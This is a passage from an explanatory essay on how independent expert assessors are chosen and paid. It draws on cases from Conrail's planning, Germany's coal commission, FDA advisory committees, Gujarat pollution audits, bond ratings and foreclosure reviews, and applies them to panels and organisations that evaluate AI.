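By the early 1970s, Penn Central and several other railways in the northeastern US were bankrupt. In 1973, Congress created the US Railway Association, a government corporation, to decide which of their lines should survive. The association had its own staff and a board that included government officials, so it was closer to a temporary agency than to an independent panel. It published its *Final System Plan* in July 1975, and a new company, Conrail, took over the selected lines in April 1976.

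For lightly used lines, the planners estimated the revenue from the traffic and subtracted the cost of serving it. Suppose a branch line earned $400,000 a year and cost $550,000 to serve, for a loss of $150,000. The planners would leave it out of Conrail unless states or shippers subsidized it, and the federal government paid much of the subsidy. This usefully combined a finding with an exemption, because anyone who thought the line was worth more than it earned had to help pay for it.

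The calculation couldn't determine how large the whole network should be, because Congress had set conflicting aims. It wanted a railway that could support itself financially, but also wanted to preserve services, competition and jobs. Closing a loss-making line improves a railway's finances but hurts the towns along it, so the planners had to decide how much weight each aim deserved. Many members of Congress had lines to defend, but they had less opportunity to bargain over each one because either house could reject the plan only as a whole. Neither house rejected it.

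Parts of the plan failed almost immediately. The planners wanted another railway, the Chessie System, to take over some of the bankrupt lines and compete with Conrail. The deal collapsed when Chessie and the unions couldn't agree on terms, so Conrail started with a larger network and less competition than the planners wanted. They had also forecast that Conrail would make a profit by the end of the 1970s, but it kept losing money and needed far more federal support than they had expected.

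Conrail made its first annual profit in 1981, and the government sold it to investors in 1987. This recovery isn't evidence that the forecast was right, because laws passed in 1980 and 1981 gave railways more freedom to set prices, relieved Conrail of its commuter trains and made it easier to abandon lines. Conrail then closed many lines that the planners had kept, which suggests that the 1975 network was too large to support itself. That network might still have been the right size for a Congress that cared about jobs and local services, as long as taxpayers were willing to cover the losses.

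### Germany's coal commission

Germany's government appointed a commission in June 2018 to recommend how and when the country should stop burning coal for electricity. Its 28 voting members came from industry, trade unions, environmental groups, research institutes and the coal regions. Many were appointed because of the interests they represented, whereas the ozone panel's members are supposed to act independently of such interests. The commission approved a schedule in January 2019 by 27 votes to one.

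The schedule started from about 43 gigawatts of coal power at the end of 2017. Capacity was to fall to 30 gigawatts by the end of 2022, 17 by 2030 and zero by 2038 at the latest, with a review in 2032 of whether to finish in 2035. That works out at:

- 2018 to 2022: 13 gigawatts in five years, or 2.6 a year
- 2023 to 2030: 13 gigawatts in eight years, or 1.6 a year
- 2031 to 2038: 17 gigawatts in eight years, or 2.1 a year

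Closures were fastest in the first period partly because owners already planned to close some old plants. Engineers could test whether the electricity grid would remain reliable at each step, and analysts could estimate the effect on emissions, but neither could establish 2038 as the only possible end date. Environmental members recorded that they wanted to finish by 2030, while the coal regions wanted time to attract other employers. The regions accepted the closures along with a promise of about €40 billion in federal support over two decades. The 2038 date was negotiated as part of this deal, so citing it as the experts' estimate of how fast Germany could safely close its plants would be misleading.

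A good argument for negotiating a date in this way is that people who have agreed to a schedule are less likely to fight it later, and a technically better schedule is of little use if the next government repeals it. The drawback is that people who took no part in the negotiations may bear the cost. Taxpayers financed the support for the regions, and a 2020 law also promised the operators of lignite (brown coal) plants €4.35 billion in compensation. Critics doubted that the operators deserved so much, because rising carbon prices might have closed some of the plants anyway.

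The schedule changed within two years. When Russia cut its gas deliveries in 2022, the government temporarily brought reserve coal plants back into the market. In October of that year, the energy company RWE agreed to stop burning lignite in the Rhineland by 2030, eight years ahead of the final deadline, but also to keep two units running longer than planned. Both changes came from new political agreements instead of a planned review. The eastern lignite region of Lusatia kept the 2038 date.

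The coalition that took office in 2025 kept 2038 as the country's final date for coal power, and the coal law requires another review in 2026. The coalition also agreed that how quickly coal plants close should depend on how quickly new gas-fired plants are built. This link has a technical basis because the grid needs power when there is little wind or sun. But how quickly gas plants are built depends partly on when the government offers subsidies for them, so a delay in its own programme can become a reason to keep coal plants open.

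## What makes an expert independent

Calling an expert "independent" means little without saying whom the expert is independent of. Nobody on the Dawes Committee worked for Germany, but most of its members came from countries that Germany owed money to. Most members of the ozone panel worked for companies that used the chemicals they were assessing, yet their estimates tended to be accurate or slightly cautious.

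### Four kinds of independence

A financially independent expert has no salary, fees, grants or shares that depend on the assessed firm. An expert who hopes for repeat business or a job at the firm also has a financial interest in it, because they could lose that opportunity by displeasing the firm.

When several parties choose the experts, it matters whether each expert is independent of the party that chose them. If a labour union nominates an engineer to a safety panel, she might feel that she is there to defend its members even if the union pays her nothing.

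Experts may also depend on the convening authority, which can have its own mistakes to hide. The manager of the FAA's Boeing office would have had an interest in the Boeing panel's report even without a stake in Boeing's profits, because the panel was also collecting complaints about how the FAA supervised the company.

Independence from a professional circle is the hardest kind to check. People who trained together, get grants from the same sources and read one another's work may share an assumption that none of them has thought to question. This reduces the benefit of having many experts. If *n* experts each typically miss the true figure by *e*, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, then:

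typical error of their average = e × √(r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

Suppose ten specialists estimate a banking system's losses and each typically misses by €20 billion. If their errors are unrelated, the average of their estimates typically misses by €6.3 billion. If shared assumptions give their errors a correlation of 0.5, the average typically misses by €14.8 billion, and adding 90 more specialists with the same assumptions reduces that only to €14.2 billion. These specialists would also agree with one another more closely than unconnected ones, so a government could easily take their agreement as evidence that the estimate is accurate, even when they share the same error.

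### Experts who thought they worked for opposite sides

Forensic psychologists call an expert's tendency to favour the side that hired them "adversarial allegiance". Studies of real court cases had found signs of it, but *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that such studies can't show whether lawyers change experts' minds or hire experts who already agree with them.

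Daniel Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, separated these explanations with an experiment. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same sex offenders' files, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Each expert met briefly with a lawyer from the supposed client, then scored the offenders on two standard risk-assessment instruments.

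Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give offenders higher scores. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert would about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the two sides scored alike. The effect was stronger on a checklist of psychopathic traits, which requires judging someone's personality, than on an instrument that relies mainly on facts such as age and past convictions. Not every file produced a clear difference, and Murrie and colleagues concluded only that some experts were biased.

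Because the researchers assigned the sides, the result can't come from lawyers choosing sympathetic experts. In real cases, lawyers do choose, which could make the bias larger. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* suggests that experts come to feel part of a team and unconsciously give more weight to evidence that helps it. The hope of more work from the same client could have a similar effect, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

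The experiment shows that skilled people can lean towards a client after very little contact. It doesn't show how much a panel would lean, because a panel's members work together and usually have no opposing side to beat. It also compared the two sides only with each other, so it doesn't show which was closer to the truth. The bias was smaller when the experts had less room for interpretation, so panel members should agree on what would count as a failing before they see the firm's evidence.

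### Drug advisers with financial ties

Advisory committees at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are a closer match. The agency asks outside specialists to vote on questions about a drug, such as whether its benefits outweigh its risks. The company that wants to sell the drug is called the sponsor.

Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She compared members who had financial ties to drug companies with members who had none. Her results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The last column of the table converts them into percentages, assuming a member without ties has a 50% chance of supporting the sponsor.

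| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

The figure for members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors was not statistically distinguishable from no effect. Their interests may have cancelled out, or specialists whom many companies want to hire may not need to please any one of them. But the difference between 1.16 and 1.49 is itself uncertain, so the result does not establish that ties to several companies are harmless.

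These votes had real consequences, but the ties were not randomly assigned. A company is likely to invite doctors who already admire its drug onto its advisory board, and they might have voted for it without the tie. The study also covers only the conflicted members whom the FDA allowed to vote, and it can't show which votes were correct.

Even a conflict of interest that strongly affects how individual members vote may not change a committee's decision. Suppose a committee has 11 members who vote independently, each equally likely to vote either way. Replacing two of them with advisory-board members who have an 83% chance of supporting the sponsor would raise the chance of a majority for it from 50% to 66%. But many votes aren't close. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied FDA drug committee meetings held between 2001 and 2004 and found that excluding members with conflicts would have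 made the margins less favourable to the drug at most meetings but would not have reversed any majority. A panel that writes a consensus report has no voting margin to examine, so a biased member's influence is harder to detect.

### Why not exclude everyone with a tie?

The case for tolerating some conflicts has three premises:

- The specialists who know most about a firm have usually worked for its industry.
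- Ties to the industry can bias their judgement.
- Excluding these specialists deprives the panel of what they know.

If all three are true, the government must accept either some bias or some ignorance.

How much an expert needs industry experience depends on the question. Someone who has never trained a large AI model may not know which internal records would reveal a problem. But an accountant can learn to assess an AI company's debts without having worked there, and the BP panel benefited from an admiral who knew about nuclear propulsion rather than refining.

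Pham-Kanter's results support the second premise for exclusive ties, though companies may choose experts who already favor them. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) goes further in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, arguing that AI companies have funded think tanks and academics for so many years that the European Commission will find it impossible to "actively manage" conflicts on its AI panel. This argument supports strict exclusion, but it also implies that few qualified people would be left.

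The third premise is the weakest. The ozone panel excluded the CFC producers' experts from its first assessment and still produced useful findings, because experts at the companies that used CFCs had much of the same knowledge. A panel can also question specialists who have conflicts of interest as witnesses without giving them a vote, as the Dawes Committee did with German officials and employers.

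Treating insiders as witnesses removes much of the dilemma, but the members still need to know enough to recognise an evasive answer. A panel therefore needs a few people with recent experience in the industry, though not necessarily at the assessed firm, and a way to limit their bias.

### Testing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to make members disclose their ties, but Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that this can backfire. They asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid when the estimate was high suggested about $20, or about $24 if they had to disclose this incentive. The people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to offset the bias. Advisers may have exaggerated more after disclosure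 because they felt free to, or because they expected their advice to be discounted. The effect on a panel could be smaller because members, unlike the advisers in this experiment, have colleagues who can challenge a bad estimate.

Disclosure also works badly if members decide for themselves what counts as a conflict. According to *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, forensic evaluators see more bias in their colleagues than in themselves, and many think willpower can correct bias. Requiring members to list every payment, grant and shareholding is therefore more useful than asking whether they feel conflicted.

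Under a recusal rule, a member stays out of decisions that affect their interests. This suits a committee that considers many companies, because a member with ties to one can still vote on the rest. If a panel assesses only one firm, a member with ties to it would have to sit out almost everything. Recusal also comes too late if the member has already influenced the question.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which funds research, illustrates this second problem. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) recounts that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sits on the project's advisory board, and that the project awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, the non-profit he founded. The government told the House of Lords that the board plays no part in choosing individual grants, which is an important safeguard. But the board's role is to guide the direction of the research, and the government's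 answer did not address what interests members had declared or whether anyone recused themselves. Kahl presents these as questions for the institution and does not accuse Bengio of wrongdoing.

Bans on holding equity (shares, or rights to them) address a large and easily measured financial interest. The US nuclear regulator bars many of its staff, and their spouses and minor children, from owning securities in the companies it oversees. If a panel member held $2 million of a firm's shares and a critical report cut the shares' value by 5%, the member would lose $100,000, probably more than the panel pays.

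Such a ban would be harder to apply to AI specialists. Many have received equity in private companies and can sell it only when the company permits. A blind trust, where someone else manages the investments, doesn't help much if the owner knows that the trust can't sell. US tax law lets federal employees postpone tax on gains from assets they must sell to avoid a conflict of interest, but it excludes the temporary "special government employees" who often sit on advisory committees.

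Former employees can still have a financial interest in a company after they leave. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the equity was worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI then said it would not take back anyone's vested equity. A panel that recruits former employees should therefore ask about such agreements as well as shares.

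An equity ban also has to cover the assessed firm's investors and competitors. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic, so a panel member with shares in one of these investors could profit from the developer's success. A member with shares in a competitor might gain from an unfairly harsh report.

Balancing a panel's membership means accepting that experts have interests and appointing people whose interests conflict. This worked for the ozone panel, where makers of rival substitutes could challenge one another's claims. But a seat meant to counterbalance industry can instead add to its influence. FDA committees include patient and consumer representatives, some of whom have ties to advocacy groups that drug companies fund. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, note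 that the agency has paid less attention to these ties than to those of the committees' scientific members.

Publishing dissents prevents a majority from hiding a disagreement, though it doesn't make anyone less biased. It is particularly useful when the convening authority wants a simple answer. But an assessed firm can use one weak dissent to argue that the experts are divided and the government should wait. Requiring dissenters to publish their evidence and calculations would make this harder. Dissent can't reveal an assumption that every member shares, so a panel drawn from one professional circle also needs people from other fields.

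### The small pool of AI evaluators

The people who can evaluate the most advanced AI models often come from the companies that build them. Paul Christiano led research at OpenAI on making AI systems follow human intentions. He then founded a non-profit whose evaluation team tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release, and in 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's evaluation body. Beth Barnes, who led that team and turned it into the evaluation organisation METR, had also worked at OpenAI. Such experience helps evaluators notice what an outsider would miss, but they may be judging former colleagues and may have learned from them which dangers to look for.

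Evaluators can depend on a company even if it pays them nothing. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that developers usually decide whether an outside evaluator gets access, and on what terms. An organisation whose reputation rests on testing the newest models would suffer if a developer stopped inviting it. Banning evaluators from taking fees or owning shares would not remove this pressure to stay on good terms with developers.

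Kalkar and colleagues also worry about ideological capture, in which one group's view of AI risk determines what evaluators examine. They think the field concentrates too much on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and too little on harm from ordinary uses, such as screening job applicants. They propose that lawmakers, rather than evaluators, decide which risks require outside evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues work for evaluation organisations, which would get more work from a broader remit. Their proposal would still reduce the influence of a single professional circle, although lawmakers would probably ask that circle for advice on which risks to include.

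### The dispute over the UN panel

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI doesn't inspect companies, but it draws on the same small group of specialists. The United Nations selected the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants, and the members chose Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Four members work mainly for large US technology companies, according to Oweke. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) lists a senior director at Google DeepMind and a research scientist at Microsoft among the members. By contrast, the EU's rules in *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025) exclude people who work for AI providers.

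Ahmed's *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* reported in September 2026 that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties are less direct than a salary from either company. How much they matter depends on whether the donor still has a financial interest in the developer, how much of the panel member's work the donor supports, and whether that support could stop.

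It is also unclear which way such a tie would bias an expert. A drug company's adviser has an obvious reason to favour its drug, but a donor with shares in an AI developer might want either a lenient report or strict rules that burden the developer's competitors. A donor that gave money because it feared an AI catastrophe might prefer an alarming report.

According to the headline of Ahmed's article, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Before the article appeared, the UN had stated publicly that panel members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. Kahl adds that these disclosures were assessed during selection, before members were nominated, and that recusal or other measures were arranged where necessary. An organization can therefore acknowledge a conflict and still have managed it properly.

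Outsiders can't check an expert's independence without knowing the expert's interests. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) found that the panel's report named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions, and included no declarations of members' interests. They stressed that these omissions were not evidence of capture. They recommended publishing each member's interests, as the European Medicines Agency does in a searchable database, and setting up a standing committee with rules on recusal. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a committee review its members' disclosures but keeps them confidential, which protects privacy but requires the public to trust the committee.

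Tucker and colleagues also noticed that the report's emphasis on advanced AI and catastrophic risk matched the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. The members may have emphasised those risks because they are the most serious, and people who think so are likely to study them. But readers can't tell whether the emphasis reflects a considered judgement or a shared outlook unless the panel explains how it ranked its topics. The report said only that "no member endorses every point", without showing where the members disagreed or why.

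The panel's independence from the UN is also disputed. The UN says that the panel's secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work and that the findings don't need UN approval. But the UN's technology envoy and his office coordinate the secretariat. Oweke recalls that governments had been unwilling to give the office that job. Tucker and colleagues want the panel's scientific work clearly separated from the secretariat, which sits in an office with its own policies to promote.

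### The US government's evaluators

A government can avoid many financial ties to the industry by employing its own evaluators, but those evaluators then depend on the government. In the US, a small Commerce Department office does this work. It is called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and until recently was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In November 2026, the Associated Press wrote in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

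The claim came from two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the office. Critics fear that it could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, which President Trump has largely trusted to police itself. Supporters think that being closer to the president could bring the evaluators more influence and money. They have little of either. Their budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of their British counterpart's.

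CAISSI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and Congress was already asking why in August. The new reporting line was described as recent, so it may not have been the cause. The Associated Press did not report that anyone had changed a finding, but the new reporting line makes the lack of published reports more worrying, because without them nobody outside the government can compare what the evaluators found with what the White House chose to do.

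The office is also easy to pressure. Its director lost his job within days of being hired in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is now its acting director. An acting director with another job is in a weak position to resist a request from the White House, particularly an informal one that leaves little record.

Formal reporting rules can help protect experts' independence. The Millstone assessors reported their findings to the company and the regulator at the same time. If CAISSI had to do the same with Congress and the White House, officials could disagree with its findings but would find it harder to suppress them. The evaluators would still depend on the president and Congress for their budget, and a future administration could replace their director.

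## What changes when the assessed firm pays

Evaluators who work for a government depend on politicians for their budget. Making the assessed firm pay avoids this dependence and saves taxpayers money. It also seems fair, because the firm creates the risk and profits from it. Assessors don't always go easy on the firm that pays them, though that is the usual objection to this arrangement. BP funded a panel that found serious weaknesses at all five of its US refineries.

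The objection mixes up four questions:

- Who bears the cost of the assessment?
- Who chooses the assessor?
- Does the fee depend on the findings?
- Does the assessor's chance of future work depend on the findings?

Suppose a restaurant has to pay for its hygiene inspection, but the council picks the inspector, charges every restaurant the same fee and bans inspectors from taking other work in the trade. The restaurant can't reward a lenient inspector. A company that picks its own auditor can reward a lenient one by hiring it again the next year.

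### When a lenient report pays

An assessor who cares only about money gains from being lenient if the extra profit is worth more than the risk of getting caught:

gain from leniency = extra profit from a lenient report − (chance of detection × penalty)

Suppose an assessor would make a profit of $200,000 if the firm hired it again. The firm has a 40% chance of rehiring an assessor that reports serious problems and a 90% chance of rehiring one that plays them down. Leniency adds (90% − 40%) × $200,000 = $100,000 to the assessor's expected profit. If a lenient report has a 5% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the assessor $1 million in fines and lost business, the expected penalty is $50,000, so the assessor is on average $50,000 better off being lenient.

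The table changes one condition at a time.

| Change | Extra profit | Expected penalty | Gain from leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| A public fund pays, but the firm still chooses | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| A public body assigns assessors at random | $0 | $50,000 | −$50,000 |
| The firm pays a $40,000 bonus for a clean report | $140,000 | $50,000 | $90,000 |
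| Repeat checks raise the chance of detection to 20% | $100,000 | $200,000 | −$100,000 |
| Leniency also adds 20 percentage points to the chance of winning consultancy work worth $1 million in profit | $300,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |

Paying assessors from a public fund makes no difference if the firm still picks them, because lenient assessors still win more work. Random assignment removes that reward, but it isn't enough if the firm can offer another. If a public body assigns the assessors but the firm can still give them consultancy work, a lenient assessor gains $200,000 against an expected penalty of $50,000.

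The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had this kind of conflict of interest. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), it earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

The model leaves out people who report honestly at their own expense. It also leaves out those who unknowingly lean towards the side that hired them, as some of the forensic experts in Murrie's experiment did. Their bias could persist even if leniency brought them no profit.

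### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times, measure pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and send the results to the plant and the regulator.

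Under the scheme, an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type, would have cost around 40,000. For what they were paid, many auditors can't have been taking all the required measurements.

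The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random and changed the rules for those plants in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund, using money raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
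- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the checks found that only 41% did. Auditors reported 73% of the plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the checks found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

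Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some cheating probably continued, since auditors still reported 39% of plants as just under the particle limit, while the checks found only 14% there.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants under the new rules. This means the new rules changed how the same firms behaved and did not merely attract more honest auditors.

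The plants under the new rules also polluted less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. For one common measure of water pollution, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. But the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, many of which were still over the limit.

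Accurate audits exposed the dirtiest plants to the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% where it was under one and a half times the limit. Better audits might therefore have achieved little if the regulator had never punished anyone. The size of the average reduction in pollution is uncertain, since a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of it. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

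### What the experiment can't separate

The researchers introduced the reforms as a bundle, so nobody can tell what central payment would have done alone, although people often cite this experiment as proof that assessed firms shouldn't pay their assessors. The auditors' fee also nearly doubled. The plants in the experiment paid nothing, so the study didn't test a levy on polluters either.

Judging by the model, the parts seem to have depended on one another. If plants had kept choosing their auditors, they could have picked lenient ones whoever paid. Without repeat measurements, auditors could have kept the larger fee and invented readings as before. Duflo and colleagues make much the same argument, and add that plants could have undermined higher official pay with secret payments.

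The evidence about the individual parts is weaker. When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the trend, while the pollution reported under the old rules did not. Something else could have changed at the same time, but accuracy pay is the obvious explanation. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old rules if one of their other clients had recently had a repeat check, presumably because they realised someone might check those plants too.

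Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from cleaner water and air. It was cheap because one technician can repeat another's measurement with the same equipment. But if two assessors disagree about whether a company's managers take safety seriously, that doesn't show that either cheated. Cheating on such questions remains hard to detect, so it matters more who chooses the assessors and who can offer them future work.

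### Bond ratings before and after 1974

A rating agency judges how likely a company is to repay its bonds. Until the 1970s, American investors paid for these ratings. In 1970, Moody's started charging the companies that issued the bonds, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this four-year gap to compare how Moody's and S&P rated the same corporate bonds between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, so a general improvement in companies' finances can't explain the change.

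S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. This lowered the issuer's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, which saves $51,000 a year on a $51 million bond issue. The increase came only from bonds with a greater conflict of interest, where the issuer probably paid a larger fee or had more to gain from a higher rating, so the new source of income probably caused the rise.

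The bond study comes closer than the Gujarat experiment to isolating the effect of payment, since S&P kept its name, its business and its competitor. But when issuers began to pay, they also became customers who could switch to another agency, so the answers to the first and fourth questions changed together. The study also doesn't show which ratings were more accurate. S&P's ratings may have been too low while investors were paying for them.

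Investors who pay for ratings have interests too. An investor who already owns a bond wants a high rating, while one who hopes to buy it cheaply wants a low one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research in which the client's position biased participants' ratings, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, but it suggests that an assessor can be biased even when someone other than the assessed firm pays.

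The Progressive Policy Institute, a US think tank, defends having bond issuers pay for their own ratings, arguing that this produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that bonds with higher ratings defaulted less often even in the mortgage markets that collapsed in 2008. This shows that the rating agencies could rank bonds, but not that their ratings were right. If an agency rated every bond one category too high, the top-rated bonds would still default least often. An investor could still use those ratings to compare two bonds, but a regulator who used them to decide how much capital a bank needs would require too little.

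### The banks that hired their own reviewers

In 2010, allegations emerged that American mortgage companies had been repossessing homes using documents that nobody had properly checked. The following April, federal regulators ordered 14 of these companies, most of them banks, to hire outside consultants to find borrowers who had suffered financially from errors in 2009 and 2010. The companies had to compensate those borrowers. The regulators called this the Independent Foreclosure Review.

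The public authority ordered the assessments, but the assessed firms paid for them and chose the assessors. This arrangement was common. At a U.S. Senate hearing in April 2013, the subcommittee's chairman said that nearly a third of one regulator's legal actions since 2008 had required a bank to hire a consultant.

About 4.3 million borrowers were eligible, and by December 2012 the consultants planned to review more than 800,000 loans. A month later, the regulators announced they were ending the review at 11 of the 14 companies, according to *Foreclosure Review* (2013), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The regulators replaced the review with payments that didn't depend on whether a borrower had suffered harm. GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014) puts these at $3.9 billion in cash for about 4.4 million people, an average of nearly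 $900 each, plus $6 billion in measures such as easier loan terms.

Three consulting firms together earned $1.8 billion from the independent foreclosure review, nearly half as much as all the borrowers received in cash. HousingWire's *The billion-dollar black eye for the independent foreclosure review* reports that Promontory received $927.5 million, Deloitte $465 million and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) $425 million. American Banker reported that $190 million of PwC's total came from the files of a single bank.

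There is little evidence that the consultants were lenient because the banks paid them. GAO blamed the failure on the complexity of the work, vague guidance that regulators kept revising, and poor monitoring of whether the consultants were consistent. The review stopped before most consultants could report, so there is no full set of findings to check for accuracy. If the consultants charged for the amount of work they did, their fees gave them a reason to work slowly and thoroughly rather than to clear the banks quickly.

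The banks did have influence over the method. The consultants' plans for choosing which files to read were part of their contracts with the banks, and although regulators reviewed the plans, their guidance left key details open. One such detail is the error rate a consultant expects to find. To estimate an error rate *p* to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence, a consultant needs to read about this many files:

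number of files = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ 0.03²

A consultant who expects errors in 5% of files needs to read 203 of them, but one who expects errors in 20% needs to read 683. Either sample size can be defended in advance, and a bank would probably prefer the smaller one. A regulator that lets the firm choose the consultant should therefore at least specify the method.

The prospect of future work was a more obvious conflict of interest. James Flanagan (2013), who led PwC's financial services practice, told the Senate that the vast majority of its consulting work had nothing to do with enforcement orders. He may have meant this as reassurance that PwC didn't depend on such orders. But banks also bought other services from PwC, so a harsh review could have cost it much more than the fee for that review. This conflict was hard to avoid because, as American Banker reported, few independent firms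 both understood mortgage servicing and could handle such a large project.

### Skilled persons in the UK

Britain uses a similar arrangement more routinely and on a much smaller scale. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can order a review of a financial firm by an outside expert, known as a skilled person. The FCA always sets the scope, and the firm pays.

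In the year to March 2026, the FCA ordered 31 skilled person reviews. The firm appointed the skilled person in 26 of them and the FCA did so in five. The FCA ordered another eight reviews between April and June 2026 and didn't contract directly with the reviewer in any of them. The FCA's *Skilled person reviews* explains that when a firm makes the appointment, it proposes its preferred candidate, whom the FCA must approve.

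The 19 reviews completed in the year to March cost £47.6 million, an average of £2.5 million each. Three of them concerned insurance firms and cost only £624,784 altogether, according to the FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026), so the other 16 averaged about £2.9 million. A bill that size would barely affect a large bank but could seriously damage a small firm that turns out to have done nothing wrong.

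The need for FCA approval changes the incentives in the model. Only 11 skilled-person firms carried out the 31 reviews, so a typical reviewer can expect to need that approval again. If the FCA finds that a report was lenient, the reviewer might lose future appointments at every firm the FCA regulates. The FCA also reads every report and already knows the firm, which should raise the chance of detection. But reviewers still get each appointment because the assessed firm proposed them.

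These figures don't show which effect is stronger. A fair test would compare the findings of reviewers that firms proposed with those of reviewers the FCA appointed itself. It would also have to adjust for differences between the firms, because the FCA probably makes the appointment when it trusts a firm least, and those firms would probably get worse reports from any reviewer.

| | Who bears the cost | Who chooses the assessor | Can the firm offer later work? |
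|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | Plant | Plant | Yes |
| Gujarat, new rules | Fund raised for the study | Researchers, at random | Not as an auditor under the new rules |
| S&P after July 1974 | Bond issuer | Bond issuer | Yes |
| US foreclosure review | Mortgage company | Mortgage company, under a regulator's order | Yes |
| UK skilled persons | Assessed firm | Usually the firm, with the FCA's approval | Often |

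### Does refusing company money make an AI evaluator independent?

AI companies choose their own outside evaluators and often pay them. Kalkar and colleagues argue that this gives evaluators a reason to be lenient so that they win repeat business, and compare it to banks shopping around for favourable credit ratings before 2008.

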